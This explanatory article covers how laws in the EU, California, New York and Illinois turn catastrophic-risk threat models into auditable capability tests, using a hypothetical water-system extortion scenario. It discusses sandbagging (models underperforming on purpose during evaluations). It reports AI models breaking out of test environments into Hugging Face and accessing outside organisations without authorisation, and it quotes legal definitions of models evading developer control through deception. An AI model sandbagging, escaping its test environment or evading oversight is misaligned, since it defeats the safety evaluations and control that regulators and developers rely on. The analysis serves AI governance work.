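# Turning catastrophic AI threat models into legally auditable tests

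## How a threat scenario becomes a legal test

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, some in force and some about to be, require developers of the most advanced AI models to assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Developers can't stage a catastrophe to see whether the model helps, so they test whether it can do tasks that the catastrophe would require and use the results to argue how great the risk is. Once a law relies on that argument, regulators, auditors and courts have to be able to follow it and find its weaknesses.

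The argument starts from a *threat model*, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can perform tasks that a threat model depends on. A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. An *audit* is an independent check of a developer's claims against stated criteria and evidence. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) prefer "risk model" to "threat model", because "threat model" comes from computer security and may narrow attention to security risks.

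### From the scenario to the outside check

A hypothetical example can illustrate each step from threat scenario to legal test. A company called Tarn has finished training a model, and its staff worry that an extortionist with ordinary computer skills could use the model to shut off a city's water and demand money to turn it back on.

That scenario already assumes that Tarn has thought of the right threats. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind this kind of testing and put comprehensive threat modelling at the top. They think a developer could perhaps justify that assumption for human misuse, if its experts can find every route that a real attacker would find. They are much more doubtful about AI systems acting on their own, since such a system may notice routes that no human has considered.

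Next, Tarn's staff break the scenario into steps. The extortionist must get into the water company's office network, cross from there to the computers that run the pumps, and stop the pumps while locking the operators out. Someone points out that this list misses a route, because the pump manufacturer has its own remote login for maintenance. An attacker who uses that login skips the office network, so a model's weakness at breaking into office networks gives no protection against this route.

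Tarn cannot test on a real water company, so its engineers build a practice network with a few office machines and a dummy pump controller. Breaking into this network is the proxy task, which stands in for the real one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for the proxy to support a claim of safety, success at it must be necessary for success at the real task. The test can overstate the risk because the practice network has no staff watching for intruders, which makes it easier to break into than a real one. It can also understate the risk because the model works alone, whereas an extortionist could combine it with other software and patient human effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty in chemical and biological testing, where evaluators mostly assess single tools but a real project might involve several AI systems, so it is unclear whether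 the tests under- or overestimate the risk.

Tarn runs the test 50 times and the model stops the pumps in three runs, a score of 6%. That score depends on both the model and everything the testers gave it, including the instructions, software tools, time and number of retries. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation.

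A score has to be compared with a threshold, but the word "threshold" is used for three different things. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, and if Tarn used more than that, its model is presumed to belong to the class with the heaviest duties. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Tarn's reads: "the model completes the whole attack unaided in at least one attempt in ten." A *risk threshold* is a stated level of expected or possible harm treated as unacceptable, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the yearly chance that a large city loses its water to an attack. Developers have mixed these up. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

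Computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. People care about risk, but estimates of it are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise deciding how much risk is acceptable, using a model of the pathways to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed that level, and making that capability the working threshold. Aviation regulators can limit risk directly because engineers have the failure data to estimate it. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that AI has no comparable history and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

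The compromise leaves out how many people would attempt an attack and how well real water companies defend themselves, because the practice network measures neither. This makes Tarn's threshold of one success in ten attempts hard to justify. At that rate, two extortionists trying each year would cause an outage every five years, while fifty would cause five a year. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), on the testing of AI agents, sensibly recommends that where no defensible threshold exists, the record should not include one made up from a score.

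Crossing the line has to have a consequence. If the score reaches 10%, Tarn's framework commits the company to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked and to monitor their use for signs of an attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that such commitments are appealing because people who disagree about whether a danger is near can still agree on what to do if it arrives. But this approach depends on the safeguards working and on the warning coming early enough to install them. Tarn does nothing at 6%, yet its next model might score 8% or 60%, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of the jump.

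Tarn then writes all of this down. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the record under the EU's code of practice has two parts. A framework fixes the acceptable level of risk in advance, and a report on each model justifies the decision to release it. Outsiders can't see anything the staff leave out, including abandoned set-ups and runs that crashed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous cyber ability. It asks the developer to document the elicitation and to have that document independently reviewed together with transcripts of individual runs.

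The outside check comes last, and the developer's choices at every earlier step limit what the checker can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for a third party to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one

Tarn's test is a *rule-out test*, which means people treat a pass as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The model passes by failing at the task. It stopped the pumps three times, so Tarn knows that it can do so, at least on that network. If it had failed all 50 times, Tarn would know only that its own testers, with their tools and their week of work, did not get it to succeed.

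*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test may pass it with better tools or further training. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now very old, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type in one set of tests. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several tries. Any safety claim based on the 5% result would no longer have held, even though the model had not changed.

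A success can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the solution from its training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore says that test material must be kept out of the training set. A doubter can check for memorisation by building a new network and running the test again, but nobody can settle a doubt about a failure this way, because there is always another method to try.

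How much is a clean result worth, then? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works it out for tests that count harmful outputs. Take two hypotheses: a model produces a certain harm at rate *p*, or at half that rate. After *n* independent trials with no harm, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis change by the factor

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

A factor of 1 would mean that the tester learned nothing from the trials. For a harm that occurs once in a hundred trials, 138 clean trials halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. That is useful evidence, and at this rate a clean run of 520 trials counts for more than one observed harm among the 520. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand trials, the same 520 clean trials give a factor of only 0.77. Below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials do not halve the odds. Kaur does not claim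 that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates. But the result does rule out the popular remedy of answering every doubt about a rare harm with a longer list of prompts.

Better elicitation helps more than a longer list. Kaur generalises the formula by replacing *p* and *p*/2 with the chance that a test procedure brings out the harm from a dangerous model and from a safe one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a single clean result divides the odds of danger by nine. If half-hearted testers would get only 20% and 10%, a clean result reduces the odds by only about a ninth. Tarn does not have the 90% figure, and Barnett and Thiergart say that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do.

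Repeating a test also does not help if the model detects it and underperforms on purpose, known as sandbagging. Fifty failures in a row would then have one cause and be little stronger as evidence than a single failure. The safety case template suggests training the model directly on examples of the task, on the reasoning that a model hiding an ability would find it hard to resist such training, but acknowledges that this has limits too. A regulator can therefore rely on a reproducible demonstration to establish that a model did something, but the strength of a finding that it did not depends on the record of who tried to make it do so, with what tools, and for how long.

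### What an auditor can check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit of an advanced AI developer as verifying the company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) divides the second activity into compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own framework, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risk. Together, the two papers give an auditor three separate things to check: the accuracy of the company's claims, its adherence to its own procedures, and the adequacy of its framework and implementation.

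An auditor of procedure would ask whether Tarn ran the 50 promised attempts before release and whether the responsible officer signed the result. The auditor can check this from dates, minutes and signatures. An auditor of accuracy would ask whether the model stopped the pumps in exactly three attempts and whether Tarn tested the same version it sold, which requires access to the model and the transcripts. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the top level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

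Adequacy concerns whether a practice network and a 10% threshold are a reasonable test of the danger to a city's water. Tarn could do badly on adequacy even with a perfect record on everything else. If its framework had promised only a multiple-choice quiz on network security, Tarn could give the quiz on time and report the marks honestly, but learn almost nothing about the danger from extortionists.

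Procedure is by far the easiest of these to write into law. If a legislature requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the company's own document supplies the criterion, so the legislature does not have to choose a number or revise it when the next model appears. Courts and accountants already handle this kind of evidence. Homewood and colleagues rated possible reviewers and found that the Big Four accounting firms were high on compliance work and low on AI expertise, while specialist testing organisations such as METR were the reverse. A law on adequacy would need reviewers with both kinds of expertise. It would also need a standard of adequacy that experts accept, and none exists yet.

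When a company is audited against its own commitments, it can make compliance easier by promising less. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review turns into box-ticking when the commitments are vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions such as pausing development. An auditor cannot show that a company broke a commitment that it "may consider" pausing. A clean compliance audit of such a document would produce *false reassurance*, confidence in safety that the result does not justify.

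### From company policy to statute

The developers wrote the first frameworks themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found the same core in all three: threat models such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication, and a commitment to test whether models were approaching dangerous thresholds. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to do the same. In the text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories commit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and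 in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep risks below them. Each company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. The text ends with a sentence that matters for any later audit: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The commitments were voluntary, and the frameworks that companies wrote were uneven. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, and every company fell below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores assessed the documents rather than the companies' conduct, and the standard was demanding, but legislators were by then building on those same documents. Under the EU's code of practice of July 2025, signatories give the regulator a framework,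 and under California's SB 53, also of 2025, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. New York passed a similar law. Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That duty begins in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so there is about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the auditing expertise it will need.

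## The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the oldest of these laws. It states developers' duties for the most capable models in a few lines and leaves nearly all the detail to a voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

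### Which models carry the duties

The duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a company that provides such a model must evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The article does not list threats, prescribe a particular test or set a score.

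*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions, so the presumption rarely affects small developers. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

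A company can contest the presumption, but it has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That would be difficult for Tarn, the imaginary company whose model might help an extortionist shut off a city's water, because it would have to argue from what its model failed to do, which is weak evidence.

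### From a list of risks to a release decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), turned the duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. If Tarn signs, it must first settle its safety framework, at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework describes the levels of risk Tarn will use, the safeguards it will need at each level, and its estimate of when a future model will pass the highest level reached so far. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that anyone could predict how big an advance the next model will be. The chapter partly allows for this by letting Tarn give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but Tarn must state its assumptions.

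Tarn then identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four *specified systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Tarn must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power. Tarn can't ignore biological weapons even though its staff worry mainly about water pumps, but it has a lot of discretion over which other risks to include.

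For each risk, Tarn writes scenarios in which its model contributes to the harm and works out the possible routes to that harm. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". Tarn's staff nearly missed one route, the pump manufacturer's remote login for maintenance. They are more likely to find such a route if they gather information from outside the model, for instance from incident databases or expert interviews. The chapter requires them to gather such information, but nothing requires them to interview a water engineer.

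Next, Tarn evaluates the model using both set tasks and open-ended testing, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, but the chapter also allows a single word such as "moderate". An auditor could easily confirm that Tarn had recorded a one-word rating but would find it much harder to show that the rating was wrong.

Tarn compares its findings with criteria it set in advance. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include *risk tiers*, which are in effect capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can already do. Tarn's threshold of successful attacks in 10% of attempts qualifies, because its model succeeded in only 6% of runs. Tarn must also leave a safety margin in case its testers did not bring out the model's full ability, the model improves after the test, or the safeguards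 fail.

Tarn would need a margin even if its testers had done everything right. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would have about a one-in-four chance of stopping the pumps three times or fewer in 50 attempts. Tarn's three successes therefore do not show that its model is below the threshold. The chapter leaves the size of the margin to the company.

If Tarn finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

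Tarn explains its decision to the AI Office in a *Model Report*, normally by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. The full report has to justify the decision and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also has to describe the elicitation and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

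If Tarn sent five random transcripts from its 50 runs, the Office would have only a 28% chance of seeing any of the three successes. But Tarn must also send any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the Office can ask for a much larger random sample.

The duties continue after release. Tarn must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If Tarn's model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of a city's water supply, Tarn would have two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first incident report. It would have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

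At least once a year, Tarn must also review whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for the risks. Homewood and colleagues treated these as separate questions for outside reviewers, but the code allows Tarn to answer both itself.

### How good the tests must be

An appendix on evaluations contains most of the provisions a regulator could use to challenge a weak test. Signatories must test with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means a result is accurate within the test setting. External validity means the result reasonably indicates how the model behaves outside that setting. Reproducibility means other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

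The glossary gives examples of how a company might show each one. For internal validity, it could use large enough samples, keep test data out of training and rerun the test under different conditions. For external validity, it could document how the test environment differs from the real world. Tarn, for example, might record that its practice network has no staff watching for intruders. These examples are useful to an auditor, but the glossary introduces them with "may be shown by", so a company that leaves one out has not necessarily broken a commitment.

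The requirements on elicitation are firmer. Tarn's testers must give the model the kind of tools it will have in normal use and minimise the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They must also at least match the skill and effort of the people who would misuse the model in the scenario. If Tarn's extortionist has a month and software that lets the model retry, a week of testing without retries breaks this rule, whatever the model scored.

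The weakness is that Tarn wrote the scenario. If it imagines a less capable extortionist, its testers have less capability to match. Samwald and colleagues did quantify an attacker in the chapter's rules on protecting models from theft, where an outside group without state backing means roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The chapter has no similar description of the people who might misuse a model.

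The testers need relevant expertise, which they can show with a doctorate or three years of work in the field, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time. The appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, while Tarn's staff had a week.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model. "Independent" excludes anyone who depends on Tarn for money, operations or management. Tarn does not need these evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To show this, Tarn must have found no materially different scenario for the new model and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

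A model already on the market before the code was published can also serve as the reference, even if nobody put it through the process, as long as Tarn knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception is probably more useful to makers of smaller models than to the leading developers, whose new models usually outscore their old ones.

Tarn can also go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Tarn must justify using either exception in its Model Report. A regulator should ask to see the terms of the public call, because a company that offers little time or money may well get no applicants.

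### State-of-the-art methods or fixed tests

Thirteen experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They moved away from fixed measures as they worked. They invited comments on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024. By the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in March 2025, they had dropped the key performance indicators, which would have shown the AI Office more clearly whether a company was meeting its commitments. Most of the numbers in the final chapter set deadlines or quantities, such as 20 business days or five samples, and none sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

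Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They explain the flexible wording in the chapter's recitals, where they call finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge" and ask readers to interpret the commitments by their purpose, because AI is developing so rapidly.

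The record of AI testing supports them. If a code had prescribed GPT-4 Turbo's original test set-up, the model would still have been rated as weak even after Project Naptime's better tools had shown otherwise. Fixed tests also reach *saturation*, when models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. And a developer that knows the test in advance can train its model to do well on it.

But flexible wording makes a breach harder to prove. If the code prescribed a test, the AI Office could show that Tarn had not run it, or that the model had exceeded the test's threshold. Under the present wording, the Office must establish which methods were at the forefront of research when Tarn tested its model, and Tarn can bring its own experts to dispute this. Companies may also test for the same risk in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Article 55 requires protocols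 that are both standardised and up to date, but methods at the forefront of research are seldom standardised.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. In Tarn's case, a certain success rate on the practice network could trigger a standard test of whether the model, with its safeguards on, still helps an extortionist. This seems better than relying on either approach alone. The Office could compare some results across companies, and the duty to use state-of-the-art methods could still cover dangers that the benchmark missed. Someone would have to keep replacing the benchmarks as models saturated them, and how convincing a good score was would still depend on how hard testers had tried to make the model misbehave.

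A more basic criticism of the code is that the AI Office must judge companies by definitions the companies wrote themselves. Tarn writes the scenario, chooses the tiers, sets the margin and decides what risk is acceptable. If it raised its threshold from one success in ten attempts to one in two, it could comply with the code much more easily.

The chapter partly addresses this objection. Tarn has to justify its tiers and explain how they keep the risk acceptable, so the Office can reject a poor justification without having a number of its own. Companies also can't lower the standard by agreeing among themselves to do less, because the state of the art goes beyond what they accept as best practice. And an "appropriate" measure is defined as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, regardless of the company's opinion.

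These are good legal arguments, but they help only if the Office has the expertise and confidence to tell a company that its threshold is too high. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, called the code a powerful incentive for developers to adopt "measurably safer practices". But as long as each company chooses what to measure, outsiders will struggle to tell whether its practices have become safer.

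### What following the code is worth in law

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets Article 55. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the code as an adequate voluntary tool, according to the Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, Samwald and colleagues wrote in the chapter that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore agree that Tarn had carried out every measure and still find that Tarn had not properly assessed a systemic risk.

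A *harmonised standard*, which is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support a particular law, would give Tarn stronger protection. A company that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers. Tarn would need to show only that it had met the standard, and the Commission would have to show why that was not enough. Article 55 lets companies rely on the code only until such a standard is published.

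The difference affects how much harm a bad test can do. If the code's methods turn out to be weak, the AI Office can set them aside and apply the duty in the Act directly. If a harmonised standard contained a weak test, companies that passed it would be presumed to comply, and the Commission would have to overcome that presumption before it could act. Standard-setters therefore need to be more careful about false reassurance than the code's drafters, even though companies would most like to see a fixed test in a standard.

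Companies that neither sign the code nor follow a harmonised standard have the same duties and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Such a company could use quite different tests from Tarn's, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its whole approach was adequate, without an agreed document to cite. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission explainer. CSET suggested in July 2025 that the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, might also shape expectations of developers outside Europe.

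### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice" in its explainer and says the Office would continue and perhaps intensify them once enforcement powers began.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a company's documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The company risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, even if its lawyers wrote it. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards or have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual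 turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. For an evaluation, the Commission can request the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't watch the tests. As written, these powers are close to the highest of Brundage and colleagues' audit levels.

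The Commission can bring in independent experts, but it has to consider whether they had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the organisations that know most about testing these models, because they often learned it by working with the developers.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can also see the documents behind the findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time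 the case spends before the Court of Justice.

A case based on the Office's own evaluation would probably survive this process better than one based on paperwork. If the Office's testers made Tarn's model stop the pumps in most of their attempts, Tarn would find that result harder to dispute than a claim that its staff should have tried harder. Article 93 also makes evaluations important. Its clause on requesting compliance with the Act's duties refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. To request safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first have carried out an evaluation that gave rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model has no such condition, but a recall would be a drastic response to a poor test.

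The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If one team spent the 20 business days that the code recommends on each of the four specified risks, it would need about four months to evaluate a single model, and the developer might have released a successor by then.

The Office's dependence on companies for information had already drawn criticism. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao's (高, 2026) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

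The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), written by a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the Office. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that the Office had used its new powers for the first time, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

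The Commission then took a harder tone in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, connected the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Office can evaluate the models itself.

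Bot Mutiny also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", and signatories of the code agree to manage risks before and after release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not yet regulate a model that escapes during internal testing, even though tests of dangerous abilities are among the likelier settings for an escape.

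## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws leave more decisions to the developer than the EU's code of practice does. California's SB 53, the first to take effect, requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The law prescribes no tests and sets no standard for how good a test must be, so a lawyer enforcing it mostly compares what a company did with what it promised.

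California adopted this approach after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and convened a working group of experts. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out general principles and took no position on any bill. SB 53 builds on the report's "trust, but verify" approach, according to a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "very light-touch". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), bills in New York and Michigan also moved away from liability and towards transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

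### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning. The law places the heaviest duties on a *large frontier developer*, a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the penalty clause names only large developers, so the smaller company faces no fine under it.

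*Catastrophic risk* is the law's central term. It means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must involve "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The model must also be doing one of three things:

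- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

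These clauses could exclude the threat that worries Tarn, an attack on a city's water. An extortionist who directs the model through each stage of the attack is supervising it, so the second clause may not apply. If he types one instruction and leaves the model to do the rest, the clause probably applies. Even then, the attack would count only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or destroyed a great deal of property. Tarn could arguably leave human-directed attacks out of its California framework, whereas the EU's code obliges every signatory to consider large-scale cyber offence.

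The definition sets a lower bar for harm than some companies had set for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counted harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage.

A second definition, of a *critical safety incident*, determines what companies have to report. It has four clauses:

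- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

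Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied Tarn's model weights and nobody was injured, Tarn would not have to report the theft. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, and Wiener called that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

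A company must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the Office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting on 1 January 2027.

### What the Attorney General can check

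The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

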